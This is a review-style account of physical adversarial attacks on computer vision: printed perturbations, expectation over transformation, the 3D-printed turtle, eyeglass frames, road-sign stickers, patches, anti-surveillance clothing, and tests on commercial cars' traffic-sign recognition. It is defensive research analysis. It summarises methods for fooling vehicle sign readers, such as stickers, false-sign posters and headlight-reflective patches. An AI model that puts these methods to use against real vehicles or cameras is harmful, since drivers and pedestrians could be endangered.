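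At ε = 16, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the examples from the one-step and basic iterative methods, and less than 20% of those from the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, sometimes 80% to 90% of those from the iterative methods. None of the changes destroyed every example. As with the printed photographs, the one-step examples were the most robust and the least-likely-class examples the least.

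Blur does more damage to an adversarial perturbation than a change in brightness does. Suppose an attack raises one pixel by 16 levels and lowers its neighbour by 16, so that the difference between them grows by 32. Brightening the whole picture by 10 levels leaves this added difference unchanged. Lowering the contrast by a tenth shrinks it to about 29, but the pattern remains. A blur that replaces each pixel with the average of the two removes the perturbation, because +16 and −16 cancel.

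The results therefore fit the explanation about subtle patterns. If the camera had defeated the iterative attacks simply by making their perturbations fainter, reducing the contrast should have done much of the same damage. The changes that mattered were blur, noise and JPEG compression, which disturb the relation between neighbouring pixels. A phone camera introduces all three to some extent, since its lens blurs slightly, its sensor adds noise and its software normally saves pictures as JPEG files.

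Destruction rates were usually higher by the top-5 measure than by the top-1 measure. A transformation undoes a top-1 success only if it makes the correct class the network's first choice again, but it can undo a top-5 success by returning that class to the first five. In the photograph test with the one-step method at ε = 16, the prefiltered rates were 39.4% for top-5 and 5.1% for top-1, so the correct class had returned to the network's first five choices for many of the pictures it still misclassified.

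### The phone app

In all of these tests, the attackers knew the target network. In a later version of the paper, Kurakin and colleagues added a demonstration without that knowledge. On a phone, they ran the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source app that labels images from the camera, and pointed it at several printed pictures. The app used a different model from the one they had used to compute the perturbations.

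One of the pictures showed a washing machine. The app labelled the clean printout "washer" but mislabelled adversarial printouts with ε = 4 and ε = 8. The researchers also showed the effect live at GeekPwn 2016, a security contest.

The attack had to transfer to an unknown model and also survive passing through a camera. The demonstration needed no QR codes or cropping program, and it ran on live video, where the camera moves slightly from one frame to the next. It shows that such an attack can work on a model the attacker has not inspected, but it covers only a handful of pictures, and Kurakin and colleagues gave no success rate.

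### How much the figures can bear

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using the one-step method with ε = 16 could expect the network to misclassify about two-thirds of the photographs, which matches the 36.4% accuracy in the table. But the network also misclassified about 20% of the clean photographs in that test, so the perturbation accounts for roughly 43 percentage points of the error rate. The network's top five predictions omitted the correct class for about a third of the adversarial photographs and 8% of the clean ones.

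Whether to subtract the errors on clean photographs depends on the purpose. An attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to care what caused it. Someone measuring how much of an attack's effect survives being photographed should subtract the clean errors, and should note that their rate ranged from 20% to 36% across the twelve random tests.

The spread among those clean photographs indicates how much chance affects the results, because Kurakin and colleagues drew new pictures for every test. Even on the unaltered files, before any printing, the network's accuracy varied from 71.6% to 85.3% between draws. With about 100 pictures, a measured accuracy of 36.4% is compatible with a true value from about 27% to 46%. The random tests therefore don't firmly establish that the one-step method is a stronger attack on paper than the basic iterative method, where the accuracies at ε = 16 were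 36.4% and 49.0% respectively. The stronger evidence comes from the prefiltered tests, where the gap between 5.1% and 60.0% is far too large to be due to sampling.

The camera position is a more serious restriction. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the photographs as "approximately axis-aligned" and reports that examples made with standard techniques fail when the viewpoint varies. A sheet of paper held flat in front of a phone is a much easier case than a sign seen from a moving car. Later researchers designed perturbations to work across a range of views, but these were usually much more visible.

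*Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* points out that the results also do not show whether the network made the same mistake before and after photographing. The experiment counted any wrong label as a survival. If the network labels an image of a dog an aeroplane on the file and a wolf in the photograph, the attack counts as surviving, even though an attacker who needed the aeroplane label has failed. The blog post's guess is that the label usually stays the same. That may be right for one-step examples, but Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples often lose their chosen label when they transfer to another network, and a camera might have a similar effect.

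### Later tests with other printers and cameras

In 2024, Xu, Szyller and colleagues repeated the basic set-up with newer equipment in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They used a colour laser printer, an iPhone 13 Pro and ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, but tested only six pictures. The network classified five of the six clean pictures correctly, both as files and as photographs.

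The network misclassified all six image files from an iterative attack (projected gradient descent with 12 steps) at every ε from 2 to 16. When the images were printed, it got three right at each of ε = 2, 4 and 8, and two at ε = 16. Its results on printed one-step images were similar, with four correct at ε = 2, three each at 4 and 8, and two at 16.

Xu and colleagues say that printing destroyed these ordinary perturbations. But in their own results, the network still got fewer adversarial photographs right than clean ones in every case, so printing did not destroy the perturbations completely. The test also doesn't reproduce the large advantage of the one-step method, but with only six pictures, getting one photograph right by chance changes the result by 17 percentage points. The study mainly aimed to test an attack that takes the printer and camera into account. This attack fooled the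 network on all six photographs at ε = 4.

Kurakin's figures also come from a single network, and whether an adversarial perturbation still works after printing seems to depend heavily on the network. The best evidence comes from a study of ballots. In much of the United States, voters fill in bubbles on paper and a scanner determines which bubbles are marked. Mahmood and colleagues trained six classifiers for this task and tested whether a blank bubble with a faint printed perturbation would count as a vote. The classifiers were common research designs, not copies of any that election equipment uses.

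They altered 500 blank bubbles for each classifier, printed them on an office laser printer and scanned them. Printing disturbed even the clean bubbles so much that accuracy fell from over 99% to under 90%, and the researchers had to add a second network that cleaned up the scans before classification. At ε = 16, which they judged too faint to notice on paper, every classifier misread every altered bubble as a file. After printing and scanning, the results were very different:

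| Classifier | Clean bubbles read correctly after scanning | Altered bubbles (ε = 16) read correctly after scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 84.8% | 0% |
| CaiT (a vision transformer) | 100% | 13.6% |
| Twins (a vision transformer) | 100% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 99.4% | 96.2% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% |
| SimpleCNN (a three-layer network) | 100% | 100% |

With the same printer, scanner and perturbation limit, the attack remained fully effective on paper against one classifier and had no effect on two others. Robustness on files did not predict robustness on paper. ResNet-20 misclassified every altered file at ε = 4, but its accuracy recovered almost fully once the bubbles were printed. CaiT classified every altered file correctly up to ε = 8 but did far worse than ResNet-20 on paper at ε = 16.

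Mahmood and colleagues did not account for the printer or the clean-up network when they computed these perturbations, so an attack that accounted for both might do better. They also point out that an attack can affect an election with a lower success rate than most laboratory tests require. In a close race where many voters leave a contest blank, misreading 5% of the blank bubbles could change the winner.

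## Objects, stickers and clothing made to mislead cameras

Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations for image files, then printed and photographed the altered images to see how many still misled the classifier. An attacker can instead account for the camera from the start by searching for one pattern that misleads the classifier in many simulated photographs. Such patterns are usually easy to see, so most of the researchers who made them disguised them as graffiti, stickers or unusual glasses.

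### Expectation over transformation

Anish Athalye and colleagues gave this idea its standard form in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the target class y* for a single image. Their method, expectation over transformation, uses the average over many viewing conditions instead:

maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))] subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε.

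Here x is the original and x′ the altered version. The transformation t might rotate, shrink or darken the picture, and E is the average over transformations drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses. The distance d compares the altered and original objects as the camera would see them. The attack minimises the average loss for the target class over all the views.

Averaging the log-probability over viewing positions favours patterns that work fairly well from all of them. A pattern that gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side has an average log-probability of −2.31. A pattern that achieves 0.6 from both positions scores −0.51, so the search selects it over the first.

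The attack cannot average over every possible view, so at each step it samples new transformations and updates the design using the average of their gradients. With a solid object, the attacker controls only the surface colours. For any pose and lighting, each pixel in the simulated photograph is a weighted sum of these colours plus a constant, so the program can use the gradients for the pixels to compute those for the surface colours.

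A pattern that has to work from many views needs coarser features and larger pixel changes. If a perturbation consists of stripes one pixel wide, alternately brighter and darker to match the signs of the gradient, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel puts every bright stripe where a dark one should be, and the pattern pushes the score the wrong way. With stripes ten pixels wide, the same shift misplaces a tenth of the pattern and leaves four-fifths of the effect. But coarse stripes can't follow the gradient pixel by pixel, so each change has to be bigger. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. By their measure of colour difference, the average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for simulated solid objects than for flat pictures, although the two tests used different images.

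### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested the method in simulation by altering 1,000 ImageNet images and viewing each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scale, brightness, noise and position. Inception v3, the network from the printed-photograph experiment, classified the views as the target class 96.4% of the time. For 200 surface patterns on ten 3D models, the rate averaged 83.4% but varied a lot from one pattern to another.

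They then had two objects made on a commercial colour 3D printer: a turtle meant to look like a rifle to the network, and a baseball meant to look like an espresso. They had picked both targets at random. To allow for the printer's errors, they added random colour shifts to the simulated views. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down:

| Object and target class | Classified as the target | Classified as another wrong class | Classified correctly |
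|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly. When it did not assign an altered print to the target class, it often classified it as something similar to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

This is strong evidence that a change of angle does not by itself defeat an attack. It is weaker evidence about distance. In the simulated views used to design the patterns, the farthest camera was only a fifth farther away than the nearest, whereas a driver approaching a road sign sees it grow many times larger.

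### Eyeglass frames

Face recognition is easier to mislead, because a person being identified often stands still and faces the camera. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), made patterned eyeglass frames for this situation. They computed each pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer, so that it did not depend on one exact pose. They printed the frames on glossy photo paper for 22 cents a pair, according to Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face* (2016).

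Three of the researchers wore the frames. The team retrained an existing face-recognition network to include the wearers, because a network can't recognise people it wasn't trained on. One version was trained to recognise 10 people and another 143, and both were about 97% accurate on ordinary photographs. The attackers had full knowledge of the networks.

When any wrong identity counted as success, each wearer succeeded at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonating a particular person varied more. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, and a woman passed as a male colleague in 88%, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. These results show that impersonation can work, but three wearers are too few to estimate reliably how often it would.

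Nextgov also reports a 100% success rate against Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, but in that test the researchers edited the glasses onto photographs instead of having people wear them. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that Sharif and colleagues later called their own frames conspicuous. They later trained a second network to generate patterns that looked like real frames, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022).

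### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, chose road signs because a camera sees them from widely varying distances and angles. Their method minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)].

The last term is again an average loss for the target class. The images xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different positions and simulated variations, because the researchers thought simulation alone might miss some physical effects. Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation δ to match the sign in each image. The mask M is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 elsewhere, so the background stays unchanged. NPS, a score from Sharif and colleagues, penalises colours a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets the weight given to the size of the perturbation.

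"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested altered stop signs on two classifiers. One recognised 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on German road signs, with US stop signs replacing the German stop signs, and was 95.7% accurate. For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the driving tests, they mounted a phone on a car and filmed as they drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away. They then classified every tenth frame.

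| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier and target class | Success from fixed positions | Success from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster of a faded-looking sign | US signs, "speed limit 45" | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers imitating graffiti | US signs, "speed limit 45" | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white abstract stickers | US signs, "speed limit 45" | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German signs, "speed limit 80" | 80% | 87.5% |

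Some of these successes were narrow. From one position, the US classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers a probability of 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop".

A more serious limitation is that the researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame, as it had when they designed the stickers. With looser, partly random crops, the abstract stickers made the US classifier output the target class about 70% of the time and the German one 60%. The US classifier still gave a wrong answer of some kind 90% of the time, and the German one 100%.

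The method also worked on household objects. A sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave "phone" from 9 of 10 positions, and another made it label a coffee mug "cash machine" from 10 of 14.

### A patch for any scene

The turtle and the stickers each belong to one object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed patch that an attacker could place next to anything. They extended the averaging to the background and the position of the patch:

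maximise E[log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))],

where A pastes patch p into image x at location l after applying transformation t. They put no limit on how much the patch could differ from what it covered.

In the best-known demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the VGG-16 network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch also on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues also tested patches of several sizes digitally, using 400 random images for each size. The patches worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster, even on a network that had not been used to design them, although they had to be larger to fool that network. The printed patch had some effect on Demitasse, a phone app by another developer, but only when the patch filled much of the picture.

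"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) describes a printed patch that can make a classifier label a banana as a toaster. Brown and his colleagues suggest that the patch works because an ImageNet classifier has to give one label to a scene that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most prominent. If so, software that labels each object separately would label the patch a toaster and still find the banana. They also question whether attackers need to hide their changes, since many systems run without anyone checking the images, and a passer-by might take the patch for art. This seems right for an unattended camera, but less so for a checkpoint with a guard.

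### The dispute over moving cars

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial road signs posed little threat to self-driving cars. They reasoned that a perturbation might work from one distance and angle, but an approaching car's camera records the sign from many, and the car can take a majority vote over the classifications of the frames.

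The researchers tested YOLO, a detector, which has to find the objects in a whole scene as well as label them, unlike a classifier. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by the iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, and the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%.

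The effect of the attack had disappeared, but by then YOLO was also missing most of the clean signs, so any effect would have been hard to detect. However, signs altered with the fast gradient sign method to fool a separate classifier misled YOLO more at 1.5 metres than at 0.5, probably because their patterns were coarser.

Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards them with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, but its detections were otherwise similar for altered and clean signs. The perturbations were large, up to 51 brightness levels, but none of the attacks accounted for changes of view. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the standard attacks of the time were ineffective against a moving camera, but little evidence about attacks designed for one. The paper left open whether anyone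 could build an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions.

The turtle and the road-sign stickers gave a partial answer to that question, but they had fooled classifiers rather than object detectors. For *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

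Lu and colleagues attributed the stickers' success in the driving test to hand-cropping. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector draws its own, less accurate box around the sign and can also use the surroundings. This was a fair criticism of the driving test, but Eykholt and colleagues had not designed their stickers for either detector, so the new test measured only whether the stickers transferred to a different kind of model. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

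Both groups did so within two months. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed patterns from videos taken while approaching stop signs and attached three printed versions to a real sign. Faster R-CNN detected two of them about as often as an ordinary sign nearby. It detected the third, which had a much more extreme pattern, in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the ordinary sign. The ordinary sign was also smaller, so the comparison probably understates the effect. When they confined the pattern to a sticker-sized area, the attack succeeded only occasionally, and only on distant signs. They concluded that the way a detector searches for its own bounding boxes may be a natural defence.

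Eykholt's group had more success with stickers. They announced the result in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and gave figures in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 divides a scene into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so an attack that hides a stop sign has to suppress the "stop sign" label in all 1,805 boxes. They minimised the highest "stop sign" probability among the boxes while randomly placing and rotating the sign in simulated scenes. They also favoured smooth patterns, which worked from farther away. They then filmed a full-size sign, starting 30 feet away and continuing until it left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

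| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two rectangular stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues designed the patterns for YOLO v2, so the results for Faster R-CNN measure how well they transfer to another model. They point out that YOLO v2 missed the sign in most frames, in direct reply to the argument about majority voting. But they give no miss rate for a clean sign filmed in the same way, so it is hard to know how much of the 18.9% the stickers caused. The stickers also did poorly once part of the sign had left the picture, which is when a car would be closest to it.

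By 2018, Lu's broad claim that changes in view make physical attacks harmless no longer held for detectors. His group's narrower point held up better, since these attacks needed conspicuous patterns, weakened outdoors and lost much of their effect on detectors they weren't designed to fool. Eykholt and colleagues tested only a detector, leaving open whether the attack would change how a whole vehicle behaves. Other researchers have since tested unmodified production cars.

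### Light, lasers and other sensors

Some later attacks don't need a printed pattern on the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a translucent sticker with dots on the camera lens, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the objects being filmed. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey several attacks that use light. In one, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. Shadows can also cause misreadings. GhostStripe uses flickering LEDs, which create stripes in the image because many cameras record a picture line by line. People at the scene can't see the stripes. Another group made reflective patches that look harmless by day and mislead sign recognition only when headlights shine on them.

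Patches resembling dirt on the road have made a lane-centring system steer to the left. Researchers have also tricked detectors into mistaking small 3D-printed shapes for vehicles when using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Others have injected false laser signals consistent with the camera image to mislead systems that combine lidar and cameras.

Combining sensors is therefore not a complete defence, though it can make an attack harder. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low, since a printed patch may be enough, but as medium for lidar and medium to high for radar. They also point out that if a vehicle merges its sensor data early, a disturbance in one sensor can spread to the shared result, whereas decisions made separately for each sensor are easier to check against each other. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, while the latest Waymo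 robotaxis have 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars. Their survey collects results from many laboratories, which used different models and conditions, so it doesn't establish how any of these vehicles would respond to an attack.

### Clothing that hides people, and clothing sold to do so

A person is harder to disguise than a road sign because people bend and turn and their clothes wrinkle. In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues printed a colourful square, about 40 centimetres wide, that could hide a person who held it in front of them from the object detector YOLO v2. Kaidi Xu and colleagues designed a T-shirt pattern using simulated views that included creases in the cloth. They reported in *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2019) that the shirt evaded YOLO v2 57% of the time when worn and 74% of the time in digital tests. An earlier pattern that did not account for creasing had a success rate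 of 18%.

Infrared cameras, which detect heat, can also be misled. Gupta and Passerone describe a pattern resembling a QR code that hid pedestrians from infrared detectors over a range of viewing angles, and patches that evaded both infrared and ordinary cameras.

Attempts to defeat face recognition with fashion began before these experiments. Sharif and colleagues mention glasses that shine near-infrared light into the camera, and make-up and hairstyles that the artist Adam Harvey designed by studying how a common face detector worked. Both were conspicuous. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes more recent research on printed nose patches and face masks, although the researchers in the mask study applied the pattern to photographs digitally when designing it.

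Some companies now sell patterned clothes as protection from surveillance. Cap_able, an Italian firm, presents its knitwear as a defence against facial recognition and says that software may take the wearer for an animal such as a zebra or a giraffe. Its demonstrations use YOLO, which detects people and objects but does not identify faces. Even if a jumper hides its wearer from YOLO, a face-recognition system can still search for the uncovered face directly. The 57% for the research T-shirt applies to one pattern and the detector it was designed for, so it does not show how well a shop-bought garment would work. A buyer also cannot know which model a street camera uses, or when its operator will replace it.

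Adversarial Fashion, a line of clothes by the designer Kate Rose, is printed with fake number plates meant to fill automatic plate readers with useless records. The clothes work only if a camera detects the plates.

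## Tests on commercial traffic-sign recognition

In 2018, Eykholt's group tested stickers that hid a stop sign from an object detector in most frames of a video. In a production car, the detector is only one part of a traffic-sign recognition system, which also decides when to show a sign on the dashboard and when to remove it. Model-level success means that an attack misleads the detector, and it is usually measured as a share of video frames. System-level success means that the attack changes what the whole product does.

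*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large-scale test of physical attacks on commercial systems. The few earlier tests on production vehicles each covered a single car model, sometimes unnamed.

### Four vehicles and three attacks

Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks, which try to stop a car from recognising a real sign. They chose three published attacks that had already worked in the physical world on models the attackers could not inspect: those by Eykholt's group, Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). They computed the attack patterns on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs.

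The researchers tested four vehicle models from leading US brands, outdoors on sunny afternoons. They estimated that these models accounted for at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign correctly.

An attack worked every time against certain functions of the commercial systems. Those functions were much more vulnerable than the research models on which such attacks are normally tested. This success did not carry over to the other vehicles and types of sign, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had reported for research models.

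A car from a leading brand can be easy to fool, but an attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on another. Jia and colleagues had reported success against a commercial system in their original paper, but the new tests showed that the result did not generalise.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues think that a major reason for the failures may be a feature they had not expected, which they call spatial memorization. Once a system with this feature detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has finished reacting to it, for example by driving past. When the researchers showed a stop sign to a commercial system for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds, the system kept the sign in memory. They found that spatial memorization is common in commercial systems.

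A car needs to remember the signs it detects anyway, because a lorry can block the view of a sign, and a stop sign may leave the camera's view before the car reaches the line. This memory also makes hiding attacks much harder, because the car will remember a sign after detecting it once. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once.

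Suppose an approach has ten such moments with independent results, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p. Hiding a sign then succeeds overall with probability p¹⁰, and a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Hiding that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall about 35% of the time, while a false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall about 65% of the time.

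| Success at each moment | Sign stays hidden throughout | False sign enters the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 90% | practically 100% |

Assuming independence is a simplification, because neighbouring video frames look alike and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If each attack either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the overall rates would be 90% for the hiding attack and 10% for the false sign. Real cases probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

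Memory also changes the earlier dispute about majority voting in moving cars. Eykholt's stickers made YOLO v2 miss the sign in most frames, so a majority vote would have missed it too. But a car with memory could store the sign from the frames in which YOLO v2 did detect it.

### A measure of system-level success

The usual model-level measure averages success over frames, so it doesn't reflect when the successes happen. In their conference talk, Wang and colleagues gave the example of a hiding attack that always fails in the first half of the car's approach and always works in the second. Its average success is 50%, but its system-level success is 0% because the car has already stored the sign. A false sign with the same pattern also averages 50% but has a system-level success of 100%.

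Their own measure accounts for this. It divides the approach, of length d, into stretches and uses the attack's measured success rate in each. It also uses the car's speed v and the shortest time t in which the system can store a detected sign. The distance the car travels in that time, v × t, sets the length of the segments in which a detection could enter the memory. The hiding attack must succeed in every segment, and the false sign in at least one.

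For example, if the approach is 30 metres long, the car travels at 10 metres per second and the system needs 0.3 seconds to store a sign, the approach has ten 3-metre segments. At half the speed, it has twenty. If the results in each segment are independent, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each one succeeds in all twenty only 12% of the time.

Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with this measure. The success rate of white-box hiding attacks fell from about 56% to about 7%, and the system-level success rate of black-box transfer attacks was about 13%. These figures are calculations based on research models, not measurements on the vehicles.

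The new measure also changed how attacks compared. One earlier group had published both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack, and hiding had looked easier by the old measure but was much harder by the new one. Some design improvements that had raised model-level success by more than 20% added only about 1% at system level. In the most extreme cases Wang and colleagues calculated, a false sign's success rate was at least 93.8 percentage points higher than a hiding attack's.

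### Other reasons for the failures

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor" in the low success rates, and this caution seems right. The commercial detectors may differ too much from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN for the attacks to transfer. The dashboard would show an altered sign whether the car detected it in every frame or detected it once and remembered it, so the vehicle tests can't separate the two explanations.

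The study was also limited to two types of sign in bright daylight, and its attacks were three to seven years old when it was published. None of the attacks adapted to the car under test, for example by using the car's responses to improve the pattern. The tests therefore measure how well existing attacks carry over to new cars, and an attacker with access to the same model of car might do better.

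### False signs on two cars

The vehicle tests concentrated on hiding signs, so the claim that faking them is easier rested mainly on the analysis of memory. Lead author Ningfei Wang told UC Irvine (2025), his university at the time of the research, that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

Later that year, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested false signs on two unnamed commercial vehicles. The signs were posters intended to look like graffiti or advertising to people but like a traffic sign to a detector. One car could not recognise stop signs, so they mainly imitated a 5 km/h speed-limit sign, and also tried a children-crossing sign on one of the cars. They drove past each poster ten times, with the poster ahead of the car or off to the side,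 while a passenger watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear.

The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. This strongly supports the prediction that making a false sign appear is easier than hiding a real one, but the tests covered only two cars and two sign types on a sunny afternoon. The attack was also newer than the hiding attacks, so comparing its success rate with their low one could exaggerate how much of the difference is due to memory.

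People were less easily fooled than the cars. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought pictures of this kind contained a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of real signs. Only 41% thought the images likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might notice something odd.

Ma and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a car had to decide whether to stop. Their false stop sign made it stop in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier attacks never did. They attribute the difference mainly to distance, since the detector detected the false sign by Zhao and colleagues only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection may be enough for a false sign to enter the memory, but it has to happen early enough for the car to react.

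### A hiding attack at night

*Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, November 2025) reported much better results for hiding signs than the 2025 daylight tests. The attack uses patches that blend into a sign by day and reflect a car's headlights at night. The researchers tested it on the 2024 Toyota Yaris and the 2024 Nissan e-Note, driving each car towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times at 5 km/h.

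| Car | Unaltered sign recognised | Altered sign recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 95% | 40% |
| Nissan e-Note | 90% | 25% |

Tsuruoka and colleagues report attack success rates of 60% and 75%, counting every run in which the car failed to recognise the altered sign. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since the cars also missed 5% and 10% of the unaltered signs. With 20 runs, the rates are imprecise. The Yaris, for example, recognised the altered sign in 40% of runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%. But the drop in recognition is too large in both cars to be due to chance.

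The effects differed between the cars. In one example, the Yaris kept displaying an earlier limit of 50 km/h, while the e-Note displayed 60 km/h, so the attack had produced a false reading as well as hiding the true one.

Tsuruoka and colleagues contrast their results with the 0% success rate of older attacks on speed-limit signs in commercial cars. Their results show that the earlier failures did not guarantee that commercial cars would resist other attacks. The attack, sign, cars and light all differed between the tests, so it is hard to say which of these changed the outcome. The cars' slow approach probably did not help the attack, because it gave them more time to detect the sign.

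They suggest that memory made the attack less successful on these cars than on research models, where it succeeded in over 93% of frames beyond 35 metres. However, they describe the memory as very brief, whereas the system in the earlier test kept a stop sign for a minute. The cars may differ in design.

Their figures for a research detector show that an attack's overall success depends heavily on the distances at which a car can store the sign. In the test with a stop sign at 5 km/h, the attack's success ranged from 62% of frames at 15 to 20 metres to 100% at 45 to 50 metres, and averaged 86% over seven stretches of road. If a car had one independent chance to store the sign in each stretch, the attack would have to succeed in all seven, which would happen only about 31% of the time. If only the three stretches beyond 35 metres counted, this would rise to 92%.

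Tsuruoka and colleagues argue that the longer distances matter most, because a car at urban speeds typically needs about 35 metres to brake. Their argument is reasonable for a fast car, but a slow one can still stop if it detects the sign late. The researchers did not test a stop sign on either production car.

The researchers also tested a defence that puts polarising filters on the headlights and the camera to block the light reflected by the patches. On research models, it reduced the attack's success rate on stop signs from 100% to 0%. For a 65 mph sign, it reduced the success rate to 0% on one type of system and 25% on another. They did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about the filters, or on the two production cars.

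### From the dashboard to the road

All three vehicle studies judged success by what the car displayed and did not measure whether a production car braked, failed to stop or changed speed. Misreading the limit matters less in a car that only shows it to the driver than in one that adjusts its speed automatically. The simulated car did stop, but a simulation can't establish what a particular production car's software would do.

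UC Irvine's March 2025 announcement described the first study in more alarming terms. It said that stickers could confuse self-driving vehicles and cause "unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations", and it quoted co-author Alfred Chen on Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's Autopilot. It mentioned that memory makes hiding a sign harder, but gave no success rates. The study tested sign recognition in consumer cars, not robotaxis.

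Chen co-authored all three vehicle studies, so independent replication would help. Replicating the first two is difficult because they don't name the cars. Wang and colleagues informed the companies whose vehicles they had tested, but withheld the names to protect the affected manufacturer and added a decoy to their published list of models. Neither their talk nor the university's announcement includes a manufacturer's response, so owners cannot tell whether their car is the vulnerable one or whether its maker has fixed the problem.

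## How attacks change when the input is a file, a message or network traffic

An attacker can change each pixel of an image independently, because any combination of valid pixel values is still an image. Attackers have less freedom with programs, messages and network traffic. Changing a single byte may crash a program, a message without its key words no longer achieves the sender's purpose, and computers discard traffic that breaks the rules of its protocol.

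A classifier's input features can also depend on one another. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flags that occur only in traffic using TCP, one of the internet's main transport protocols. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) describes four features that must add up to 1. Values of 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 are possible, but if an attack raises the first to 0.5 and the last to 0.4, the total is 1.36, which no real data could produce.

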